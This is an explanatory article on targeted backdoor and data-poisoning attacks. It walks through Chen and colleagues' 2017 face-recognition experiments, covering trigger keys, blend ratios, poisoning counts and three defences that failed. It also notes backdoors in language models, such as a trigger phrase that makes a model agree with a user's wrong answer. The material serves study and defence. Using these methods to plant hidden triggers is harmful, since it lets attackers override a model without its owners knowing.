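# Targeted backdoor attacks on deep learning systems: the 2017 attack and its successors in language and translation models

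## Background: learning from examples, and tampering with them

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually plant the behaviour by adding a few examples to the data the model learns from. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes such an attack on face recognition, in which anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses could pass for a person the attacker had chosen. Other researchers have since applied the idea to text classifiers, translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots.

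These attacks exploit the ordinary way in which deep learning systems learn. A camera that replaces staff badges at an office door can serve as an example. It photographs whoever stands in front of it, identifies the employee, and opens the doors that employee may use. Chen and colleagues had the same setting in mind, and noted that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, already used face recognition this way.

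### How a network learns to put names to faces

Suppose the company has 200 photos of each of its 100 employees, 20,000 in all, and each photo is labeled with the right name. A computer stores a photo as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. A model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels is called a classifier.

The classifier here is a deep neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes each sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. Layer i computes aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where φ is that function and the numbers in Wᵢ (the weights) and bᵢ are the network's parameters. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs and say that a typical system has hundreds of millions of them, none of which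 are set by hand. In an image network, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer gives each of the 100 names a score between 0 and 1, and the camera picks the name with the highest score.

Training sets the network's weights. Early on, the network might be given a photo of an employee named Anna and assign her name a score of 0.20. A common measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right name, here about 1.61. The training algorithm calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Afterwards, Anna's score on that photo might be 0.25 and the error 1.39. The algorithm repeats this with small batches of photos until the average error stops falling. In general, it looks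 for the weights θ that minimize the sum of L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all training examples, where xᵢ is a photo, yᵢ its label, f_θ the network and L the error.

This procedure never checks whether a label is true. If a photo of the receptionist is labelled with the director's name, the procedure adjusts the weights towards predicting "director", just as it would for a correct label.

A network with so many parameters can fit its training photos almost perfectly, so a good fit is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore test it on photos kept out of training. Our company might set aside another 1,000 photos, ten of each employee, and count how many the finished network identifies correctly. This test set is the main evidence a buyer has that a model works, but it can only expose failures on the kinds of input it contains. If nobody in the 1,000 photos wears a certain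 pair of glasses, the test can't show what happens when somebody does.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Few organisations train a large network from scratch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of backdoors in models from outside suppliers, contrasts training from scratch, which takes weeks of computation on many processors, with adapting an existing model, which takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. The long first training on broad data is called pretraining, and the shorter later training for a particular use is called fine-tuning. The door company could download a network that somebody else had pretrained on a large collection of faces, leave its lower layers unchanged, and train only the last layer on the 20,000 staff photos.

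That is cheaper, but it gives an attacker two targets, the company's own photos and the downloaded network, whose training data the company has probably never seen. Current general-purpose AI is also trained in two stages, with fine-tuning as part of a broader second stage known as post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

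A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pretraining needs no human labels, because the right answer at each point is the token that came next in the original document.

A translation model translates a sentence one token at a time, choosing each token based on the source sentence and the translation so far. It learns from sentences paired with their translations, which serve the same purpose as the employee's name in the door example.

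### Data poisoning and its three aims

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The attacker may falsify the labels, alter the inputs and leave the labels correct, or change both. At our office, the attacker could be a contractor who helps to collect the staff photos. Chen and colleagues likewise assumed that one insider or intruder in a data-collection team would be enough. Poisoning does not always require inside access. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases. Tay was designed to learn language from its users, some of which turned out to be offensive statements.

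The contractor can tamper with the photos for different aims, the crudest of which is to lower the model's overall accuracy. The contractor shuffles the names on several thousand photos, and the finished system turns away staff all over the building. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a similar attack on a spam filter. Attackers trained the filter on "spam" stuffed with words from legitimate email, so it began to block legitimate email. Ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal such sabotage, as well as cruder attacks on a single label. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack that poisoned 10% of the data for a jointly trained model and made it misclassify one class 99% of the time. They point out that testing the model on a held-out set would have revealed the attack.

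A second aim is to change the answer on one input. The contractor has a photo of an accomplice and wants the system to identify it as the director. The poisoned examples shift the network's behaviour just around that image, and the accomplice presents it unaltered. Accuracy on everyone else barely changes, so the test set is of little use for detecting the attack. This attack is less flexible because the attacker has to know the input in advance. Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks built for specific test inputs should not be expected to work on others, even those of the same class.

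Planting a backdoor removes that restriction. The contractor adds 20 photos of various people, all wearing the same unusual purple glasses and all filed under the director's name. At first the network gets these photos wrong, which adds to the total error. The glasses are the only thing the photos share that could link them to the director's name, so weights that make this connection reduce the error. If no clean photo contains the glasses, the connection doesn't add error on the clean photos. The network could also memorise the 20 photos one by one, so experiments are needed to show whether it learns to respond to the glasses instead, and only to those glasses. Once the connection is in place, people who never appeared in the training data can put on the glasses and walk in as the director. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) makes the same distinction between targeted poisoning,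 which works on a predefined, unmodified input, and a backdoor, which works on many inputs but requires someone to add the trigger to each.

The word "targeted" has two meanings in this literature. In the surveys, "targeted poisoning" means the second aim, an attack on a chosen input. In the title of the 2017 paper, "targeted" refers to a chosen output, because the system is meant to identify anyone wearing the glasses as the director. Cinà and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating which inputs an attack affects separately from which wrong answer it produces. They call an attack with one prescribed wrong answer "error-specific".

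An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoning the data. Someone who runs the training on the company's behalf can change the procedure or set the parameters directly, and this was the kind of supplier that Gu and colleagues worried about. They compare the result to two networks side by side, one that recognises faces and one that only detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. An attacker normally cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture, so the training has to fit both jobs into the same set of weights.

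### Adversarial examples and software backdoors

An intruder may be able to fool the camera without touching the training photos. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", reported that a change too small for people to see could arbitrarily change a network's prediction for an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture altered so that people see no difference, but the network no longer identifies the animal correctly.

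The alteration is calculated rather than random. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to networks' largely linear behaviour. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, with weights of average size 0.01 and brightness measured from 0 to 1. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. No single pixel changes noticeably, but because every change raises the sum, together they can change the network's decision.

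An adversarial example exploits an error that already exists in a network nobody has tampered with; Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker creates the error first and exploits it later, which is why Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that needs control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. The two attacks can look similar in use. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with printed glasses, but as Chen and colleagues point out, those glasses had to be specially made for each wearer. A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary pair from a shop that anyone who knows about the backdoor can borrow, and it should have no special effect on a network trained without the poisoned photos.

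It also follows that a complete defence against adversarial examples need not stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even with such a defence, because people build neural networks to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. The argument seems right for a visible trigger such as a pair of glasses, since a network that ignores invisible changes to pixels must still respond to visible objects to tell employees apart.

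The name "backdoor" comes from conventional software, where it means a hidden way around the normal checks. A dishonest programmer might add a line to the door system that opens every lock for one secret staff number. Such a line can be hard to spot. In 2003 an intruder tried to sneak a two-line change into the source code of the Linux operating system. The change looked like a permission check, but it granted full control because it had one equals sign where a comparison needs two.

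Both kinds of backdoor depend on a secret and stay hidden in normal use. But the poisoned door camera has no malicious line of code to find. The program that runs the network is unchanged, and the backdoor is in the values of a great many parameters, none of which has a readable purpose of its own. Reinstalling the software from a trusted copy would not help if the company then loaded the same parameters, and retraining from scratch would not help if the contractor's 20 photos were still in the folder.

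### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe a backdoor mainly with three numbers. The first is the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the training data. With n poisoned examples added to N clean ones, the rate is n/(N + n), so the contractor's 20 photos added to 20,000 clean ones give 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. The count is useful alongside the rate, because the same 20 photos would be only 0.001% of a collection of two million.

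Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, here the 1,000 held-out photos. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker-chosen output. To measure it, an evaluator could take 50 new photos of employees in the purple glasses and count how many the network names as the director. The director should not be among them, since a correct answer would then count as a success for the attacker. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison might look like this:

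| | Trained on clean photos | Trained with the 20 poisoned photos |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photos named correctly | 972 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Photos with the glasses named as the director | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 92% |

A gap of two photos in a thousand is well within chance, so it would give the owner no reason to suspect anything. Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. A broken network that labeled every photo "director" would have a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be 1%, and staff would quickly notice the problem.

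The measures apply to text with little change. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. In the poisoned versions, a short phrase at the start of the question makes the model agree with the user instead. Attack success rate is the share of questions containing the phrase for which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it is close to 100% in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when the phrase is absent, and it stays at about 88% for these models.

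## How the 2017 paper defined a backdoor

Chen and colleagues define the attack by what the attacker wants from the finished model. They describe the attacker with a triple, (yᵗ, k, Σ). The target label is yᵗ, such as the director's name in the door example, and k is the key, their word for the trigger. Σ is a function that turns the key into a set of inputs, Σ(k), which they call backdoor instances. If the key is an image of purple glasses, Σ(k) is the set of all photos of faces wearing those glasses.

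The attack succeeds if, for inputs xᵇ in Σ(k), the probability

Pr(f_θ(xᵇ) = yᵗ)

is high, for example above 90%. This probability is the attack success rate. The attacker also wants high clean accuracy, and in their evaluation Chen and colleagues looked for more than 95%. They allow for an extra condition, that the score for the target label must exceed some threshold, because a security system may refuse to open a door on a weak match.

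The definition doesn't specify how the tester draws inputs from Σ(k), and the probability depends on that choice. An attack that succeeds on 90% of well-lit photos taken from the front could succeed on a much smaller share of photos taken from the side, so a success rate means little without a description of the test photos.

The triple also leaves out training data, so it covers an insider who edits the network's parameters directly. Chen and colleagues call the general case a backdoor attack, and one carried out through training data a backdoor poisoning attack. Every poisoned example in their attacks has the target label.

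A model could meet these conditions and still admit people in any purple glasses, or in any glasses at all. Ordinary test photos rarely contain anything like the trigger, so the model could keep its clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a wrong-trigger test. They made inputs with a different key and wanted the model to give none of them the target label.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, includes both requirements in the definition. A rule V marks each input as a trigger, V(x) = 1, or not, V(x) = 0. The attacker succeeds if the backdoor fails to activate on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and activates on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. A backdoor with an imprecise trigger can still meet this definition, because ε₀ limits only the average false-alarm rate. If one ordinary photo in 10,000 shows similar glasses, the backdoor can activate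 on all such photos and still have a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The definition covers attackers of very different strengths, so Chen and colleagues also specified what their attacker could do. This black-box attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the parameters that training will produce, and so has to choose a trigger without calculating which pixels would influence the network most. However, the poisoned photos can affect whichever network the company trains on them, while an attack tuned to one network may fail on another.

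The attacker also has no access to the rest of the training data, which Chen and colleagues thought would be costly to obtain in industry. To simulate this, they split one collection of face images into three parts with no images in common, for training, for making poisoned examples and for testing. Their attacker had no training images but still knew a good deal about the data, having images from the same collection, which its makers had aligned in the same way. The split therefore doesn't test how well an attacker would do with unrelated photos such as holiday snapshots. The attacker must also know that the director is one of the people the system will learn to recognise.

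The number of poisoned examples, n, has to be much smaller than the number of clean ones, N. Earlier poisoning research often assumed control over a large share of the data, such as 20%. At the door company, that would mean adding 5,000 photos to the 20,000 clean ones. Chen and colleagues aimed for between five and about fifty, few enough for the lone insider they had in mind to add.

Finally, people should hardly notice the key, even when they look at the poisoned photos. Reviewers are then less likely to delete the photos, and outsiders are less likely to discover the key and use it themselves. But a reviewer who knows the receptionist or the director would still be suspicious of a photo of the receptionist labelled with the director's name, with or without glasses. The attack also requires someone who can attach false labels, which is plausible in the setting that Chen and colleagues had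 in mind, where an in-house team does the labelling. Later researchers removed this requirement with "clean-label" backdoors, where the attacker cannot change the labels. According to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, these typically take more poisoned examples.

Chen and colleagues also wanted the trigger to work as a physical object in front of a camera. Such a trigger is hard to keep unnoticed, and much of their design is an attempt to meet both goals.

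### One photo as the key

An input-instance key is a complete input, for example a single photo of the attacker's face. Chen and colleagues build the set of backdoor instances by adding noise to it:

Σ(k) = { clip(k + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5 }

A colour photo of H × W pixels is a list of H × W × 3 numbers from 0 to 255, giving the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The function adds a separate random amount between −5 and 5 to each number. The clip operation then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 255 to 255, so 253 + 4 becomes 255. The noise simulates the small differences that cameras introduce.

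The noisy versions of a photo look the same to a person, but each is a different input to the network. One of the networks in the paper takes images of 47 by 55 pixels, which have 7,755 color values. Even if the noise is limited to whole numbers, there are up to 11 choices for each value, so one photo can have up to 11^7,755 versions.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker draws a few of these versions, labels them all as the director and adds them to the training data. Later the attacker presents other versions, which the network has never seen. Chen and colleagues expected the network to label these as the director too, because they come from the same distribution as the versions it was trained on. The versions are so similar that the attacker needs to add very few of them to the training data.

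Pixel noise changes a photo only slightly. A second photo of the same person will differ in pose, expression and lighting, any of which can change a pixel by far more than 5. Chen and colleagues introduce the attack with a person whom a face recognition system misidentifies as someone else, but Σ(k) contains only near-copies of one photo. An attack could therefore succeed on all of Σ(k) and still fail when the attacker stands in front of the camera.

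### A pattern as the key

A pattern key can be any image, and need not be a valid input. Chen and colleagues used pictures of glasses, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. An injection function Π combines the pattern k with an ordinary photo x into a new photo, Π(k, x). Σ(k) contains every photo that carries the pattern, whoever is in it. This set is much larger than the set of near-copies of one photo, so the attacker typically needs more poisoned examples.

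The simplest way to inject a pattern is to blend it into the whole photo:

Π(k, x) = αk + (1 − α)x

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the blend ratio. Take one pixel with a brightness of 200 in the photo and 50 in the pattern:

| Blend ratio α | Calculation | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 200 | 197 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 | 170 | −30 |
| 1 | 1 × 50 + 0 × 200 | 50 | −150 |

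Blending moves each pixel a fraction α of the way from its original value x to the pattern's value k, a change of α(k − x). At α = 0.02, no pixel can move by more than 0.02 × 255 = 5.1, about as much as the noise in the single-photo attack. But that noise differs from image to image, while blending pulls the same pixels towards the same values in every poisoned photo, so the network can learn from the regularity even when a person can't see it.

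Blending is easy to do to a file and hard to do in front of a camera, since nobody can arrive at a door with a faint cartoon spread across their face and the wall behind them. Chen and colleagues therefore also pasted accessories onto faces:

Π(k, x)ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ where the accessory covers pixel (i, j), and xᵢⱼ elsewhere

The pixel from the table changes from 200 to 50 if it lies under a lens and stays at 200 if it lies on a cheek. The attacker can get much the same result by wearing the glasses, but anyone who reviews the training photos can see them.

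Their last method blends the accessory into the photo and leaves all other pixels alone:

Π(k, x)ᵢⱼ = αkᵢⱼ + (1 − α)xᵢⱼ where the accessory covers pixel (i, j), and xᵢⱼ elsewhere

The other two formulas are special cases of this one. If the pattern covers the entire photo, the "elsewhere" case never applies, and the formula reduces to ordinary blending. If α = 1, the covered pixels become 1 × kᵢⱼ + 0 × xᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ, which is pasting.

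Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, use a more general formula, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, where δ is the pattern and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m gives every pixel its own blend ratio. Setting m to 0.2 on the glasses and 0 everywhere else produces a faint pair of glasses. The mask can also fade gradually towards the edge of a lens, which the 2017 formulas can't do because they use a single α.

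### Faint in training, strong in the attack

The attacker can use one blend ratio for the poisoned photos, α_train, and another for the attack, α_test. People may look through the training photos, so a small α_train is safer because it makes the trigger harder to see. At the door the attacker only has to get past the camera, so α_test can be larger, and Chen and colleagues found that attack success rose with α_test. For the blended glasses they chose α_train = 0.2 and α_test = 1, which gives the pixel under the lens a value of 170 in the poisoned photo and 50 in the attack. Setting α_test = 1 is equivalent to wearing the glasses, so the attacker can easily use the trigger in person.

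Chen and colleagues observed that a network trained on the faint pattern also responds to a strong one. They don't derive this, but a simplified model makes it plausible. Suppose the network computes the director's score as a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x. Blending the pattern k into the photo x changes this sum by α w·(k − x). Training on photos with α = 0.2 adjusts the weights until the change is large enough to give "director" the highest score, say an increase of 4. With the same face and weights, α = 1 gives an increase of 20.

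Real networks are not linear, so the increase won't be exactly five times as large. Still, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that networks behave linearly enough to make adversarial examples possible, and the same tendency would help here. However, a network trained on the strong pattern may not respond to a faint one.

A faint pattern can also be harder to learn. Black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face than sunglasses, needed many more poisoned examples when Chen and colleagues blended them in faintly. Some patterns are also easier for human reviewers to notice. At α = 0.2, the Hello Kitty image shows up like a watermark, while the random pattern is still hard to see, so an attacker who uses random noise can use a higher blend ratio.

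### How secret the key is

Chen and colleagues compare the key to the password in a software backdoor, which only the attacker knows and can use. Their formal conditions do not require the key to be secret, however, and a pair of glasses from a shop would be hard to keep secret, because somebody might buy the same pair by chance or see the attacker wearing them.

Kaneko considers whether a more elaborate trigger could be secret in the cryptographic sense. With digital signatures, the owner of the secret can easily produce valid signatures, but other people can't work out how to, however many they see. An equivalent trigger would follow a rule that a defender could not reconstruct, even with full access to the model and many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs.

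Kaneko proved that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels, it cannot be too hard for a defender with enough labelled examples to learn. Suppose that training on m labelled examples produces a model that fires only on triggers. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has those examples, though obtaining them may be the hardest part. It also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor, so it doesn't strictly cover an attacker who trains with faint glasses and attacks with real ones. In that case, however, the glasses would be a fairly obvious clue to a defender who caught a few people wearing them.

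*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a stronger attack, in which only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor. The attacker trains the model and can manipulate the randomness of the training algorithm, which the 2017 attacker can't do.

### Is one memorised photo a backdoor?

Suppose the contractor labels five noisy copies of an accomplice's photo with the director's name, and the network learns to identify that photo as the director. Under the 2017 definition, this is a backdoor with an input-instance key, though it also closely resembles an ordinary labelling error that the network has memorised.

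Several later definitions would exclude the single-photo attack. The NIST taxonomy would class it as targeted poisoning, because the photo contains no separate pattern or trigger. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a trigger as a pattern that is easy to apply to any input. Tao and colleagues require that the same transformation flip most of the victim's clean samples, and a single photo doesn't transform anything.

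By contrast, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat the trigger as one particular input, x*. In their formal game, the attacker replaces a function f, which gives yes-or-no answers, with another function, f*. The two must give different answers on x*, but may disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs overall. The input x* is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, and the attacker's method has to work for whatever comes up. Christiano and colleagues include this rule because defence would otherwise be impossible. The memorised photo fits their idea well, since the contractor could have done the same with almost any photo.

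Under the 2017 definition, whether a memorised, mislabelled photo counts as a backdoor depends on Σ(k). If that set contained only the exact photo k, every such photo would satisfy the formula. Chen and colleagues require the attack to succeed on versions of the photo that were not in the training data, so the network has to generalise, though only very slightly when the noise is ±5. The narrower definitions seem more useful for comparing attacks, because fooling a system with near-copies of one photo is much easier than fooling it with any stranger wearing the right glasses.

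### Can a backdoor arise by accident?

The formula can also hold without the contractor, when nobody has planted anything. Suppose the director happens to be the only employee who wears purple glasses in the staff photos, and the network learns to associate the glasses with the director's name. If it then identifies a visitor in similar glasses as the director, this fits the formula, with the glasses as k and the director as yᵗ, and the system's clean accuracy is still fine.

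Associations like this are common. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes how some models for detecting whether one sentence contradicts another answered "contradiction" whenever a word like "nobody" or "never" appeared.

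Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for such weaknesses and found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. A classifier of film reviews classified 90% of test samples differently when they contained the word "tomatoes".

Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors because attackers can exploit them just as easily as planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. In software security, Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* makes a similar distinction, defining a backdoor as an intentional construct that the system's implementer knows about and its user does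 not. Chen and colleagues are also closer to requiring intent. The director's glasses would satisfy their formula, but they describe an adversary who creates the backdoor, and in this case there is no adversary.

A definition based on intent is hard to apply because nobody can determine intent by inspecting a finished network. In principle, one can test for a planted trigger by retraining the network without the attacker's examples. The trigger should then stop working, while the tennis ball would still have its effect. But this test requires knowing which examples the attacker added.

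The training data may not show whether there was an attack either. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos. The edited photos were at least somewhat realistic and still correctly labelled, but they made the classifier more likely to classify pictures of other things as "cat" if they contained a hat. Someone who found this dataset would have no firm way to tell whether the hats were an attack or a coincidence. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that any defence has to make assumptions about what normal data look like or how attackers behave.

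A stranger gets in either way, but the door company needs to respond differently in each case. If the association is accidental, the company can add photos of other employees in purple glasses and retrain the model. If someone planted it, the company also has to find out who had access to the photos and what else the attacker changed.

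## What the face-recognition experiments showed

Chen and colleagues first added their keys to digital photos, then photographed five friends wearing real glasses. In the digital tests, a few dozen poisoned examples were usually enough to implant the backdoor, though not for every pair of glasses. Results from the camera tests varied much more.

### The data and the two networks

The photos came from YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of aligned face images taken from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They reserved ten images of each person for testing, 12,830 in all.

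There are only about two videos per person, so a person's training and test images will often come from the same clip. This makes the test easier than recognizing staff with an office camera, because their clothes and the lighting change from day to day.

The first network, DeepID, has nine layers and takes images of 47 by 55 pixels. Chen and colleagues trained it from scratch for 450 epochs, or rounds of training, and it correctly identified the person in 97.83% of the clean test photos. They kept the version that did best on the test photos, so this figure slightly overstates its accuracy.

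The second network, VGG-Face, has 38 layers and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Other researchers had pretrained it on 2.6 million photos of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept the first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer, which gave a clean accuracy of 99.56%.

In both cases, a face counted as recognised only if the highest score was above 0.85. Otherwise the result was recorded as "not sure". The wrong-trigger tests had no threshold, so that even a low-scoring identification as the target would count against the attack.

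### A single photo

For the single-photo attack, Chen and colleagues picked a random photo, added five noisy versions of it to DeepID's training data and labelled them all with another person's name. They then tested the trained network on the original photo and 20 new noisy versions. In all ten runs of the experiment, the network labelled every one of these images with that name, with scores close to 1. Accuracy on clean photos stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. When they tested a different photo in place of the original, the network never gave that name.

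The noise was so slight that the network only had to recognise a picture it had already seen. The experiment still shows that five copies among hundreds of thousands of images are enough to make a network memorise a false label.

### Blended patterns

Chen and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty image or the random noise into photos of various people for training. To measure success, they blended the same pattern into every clean image in the collection. The table gives some of the attack success rates for DeepID.

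| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Blend ratio in the attack | 115 poisoned examples | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.44% | 95.70% | 99.61% | 99.99% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
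| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |

The highest success rate with 115 examples, 97.43%, came from using much stronger noise in the attack than in training. When the noise was equally strong in both, the attack worked only about half the time.

The percentages cover a very large number of photos, but Chen and colleagues report repeated training runs only for the single-photo attack, not for these attacks. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the Hello Kitty attack did better with a fainter training pattern when it used 115 examples, but worse when it used 230.

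Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned examples. The largest drop, to 95.59%, came with 1,154 examples of the faintest Hello Kitty, and amounts to nearly 290 extra mistakes on the 12,830 test photos. A photo with 2% of a cartoon mixed in is hard to tell from a clean one, so learning the wrong name for more than a thousand such photos probably led the network to misidentify some clean faces too.

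### Glasses

Chen and colleagues took pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses from the internet and pasted them onto faces in three sizes. At the medium size, 57 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of around 90% with either pair. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so it would not have alerted the system's owner to the attack.

When Chen and colleagues instead blended the glasses faintly into the training photos, at a ratio of 0.2, the purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned examples. The black frames mostly failed. The large ones worked only 7.25% of the time with 57 examples, and the medium ones 22.13% with 115. With 577 examples, every pair and size worked more than 90% of the time.

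A thin frame covers less of the face than sunglasses and may be only a pixel or two wide in an image of 47 by 55 pixels. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, around 50 examples are enough for a success rate above 90%, which is true of the sunglasses but not of faint black frames. At the door company, 577 photos would be almost three times as many as the director's own 200.

The backdoors also seemed precise. When Chen and colleagues put reading glasses or sunglasses other than the trigger pair on the faces, the network never classified them as the target. They show one such pair of each type and do not report how many they tried.

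### How small is 57 photos?

Chen and colleagues compare their poisoned examples with the whole training set, and 57 out of about 600,000 is only about 0.01%. The poisoned examples make up a much larger share of the images labeled as the target person, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The average person in the collection has about 600,000 / 1,283 ≈ 468 images, so 57 photos added under that person's name would make up 57 / (468 + 57), or about 11%, of the images with that label.

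A reviewer's chance of noticing the attack therefore depends on which photos they check. Checking 1,000 random photos from the collection would give them about a 9% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but if they opened the target's folder, one photo in nine would show somebody else.

The training method also affects the share of a target's training images that are poisoned. Because some people had far more images than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in each epoch, for a total of 115,470. If they drew the poisoned photos in the same way, about ten of an average target's 90 images would be poisoned, compared with about 33 for a target with only 100 clean images.

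The paper does not specify whether the poisoned photos went through this draw. The counts 57, 115, 577 and 1,154 are almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, the number of images in one epoch, so the researchers may have used that number as the size of the training set. If they added all 57 poisoned photos to every epoch, these would make up 39% of the target's 147 images. Either way, the network was trained on wrong faces under the target's name much more often than "0.01%" suggests.

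### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of stopping the attacks. The simplest was to count the images under each name, since the attacker has to add some to the target's. This didn't help because the clean data were already so uneven that a few dozen extra images did not stand out. Counting might work better for the door company, where a director with 257 photos would stand out if every other employee had exactly 200.

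Next they tried to filter out the poisoned images by looking for unusual ones. They averaged all the training images, measured each image's pixel-by-pixel distance from the average, and removed the most distant 5%. This removed none of the poisoned images in either the single-photo attack or the attack using faintly blended glasses. Deleting 5% of the images at random would remove about three out of 57 poisoned images on average.

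The failure is unsurprising because a noisy copy of an ordinary photo is about as far from the average as the photo itself, and faint glasses barely change the distance. The combination of face and label makes the image suspicious, but this defence ignores the labels. We can therefore infer little from this result about better detectors.

The third defence was to use a network that somebody else had pretrained on clean data. The experiments tested this with VGG-Face, because the poisoned photos could affect only its last layer. The table compares its results with those for DeepID, with the number of poisoned examples in brackets.

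| Key | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Single photo | 100% (5) | 100% (5) |
| Hello Kitty, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 in the attack | 95.70% (230) | 92.70% (1,154) |
| Random noise, blended at 0.2 and 0.5 | 97.43% (115) | 99.86% (11) |
| Medium purple sunglasses, pasted | about 90% (57) | 86.30% (115), 93.13% (230) |
| Medium purple sunglasses, blended at 0.2 in training | above 90% (57) | 85.44% (577), 95.12% (1,154) |

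With clean pretraining, the attacker needed more than ten times as many poisoned examples for the faint sunglasses, but only about a tenth as many for the random noise. One possible explanation is that the last layer can only use what the frozen layers pass on. Layers trained on faces may respond very little to a faint tint around the eyes. An image full of noise may produce a response unlike that of any face, which the last layer can easily link to a name.

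The comparison between DeepID and VGG-Face shows that a backdoor can fit into the last layer alone. A company that downloads a clean network is therefore still exposed if its own training photos are poisoned. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because VGG-Face is also much deeper than DeepID and takes larger images.

### Five people in front of a camera

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used two ordinary pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and reading glasses with red frames. They photographed each of the five friends in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 photos.

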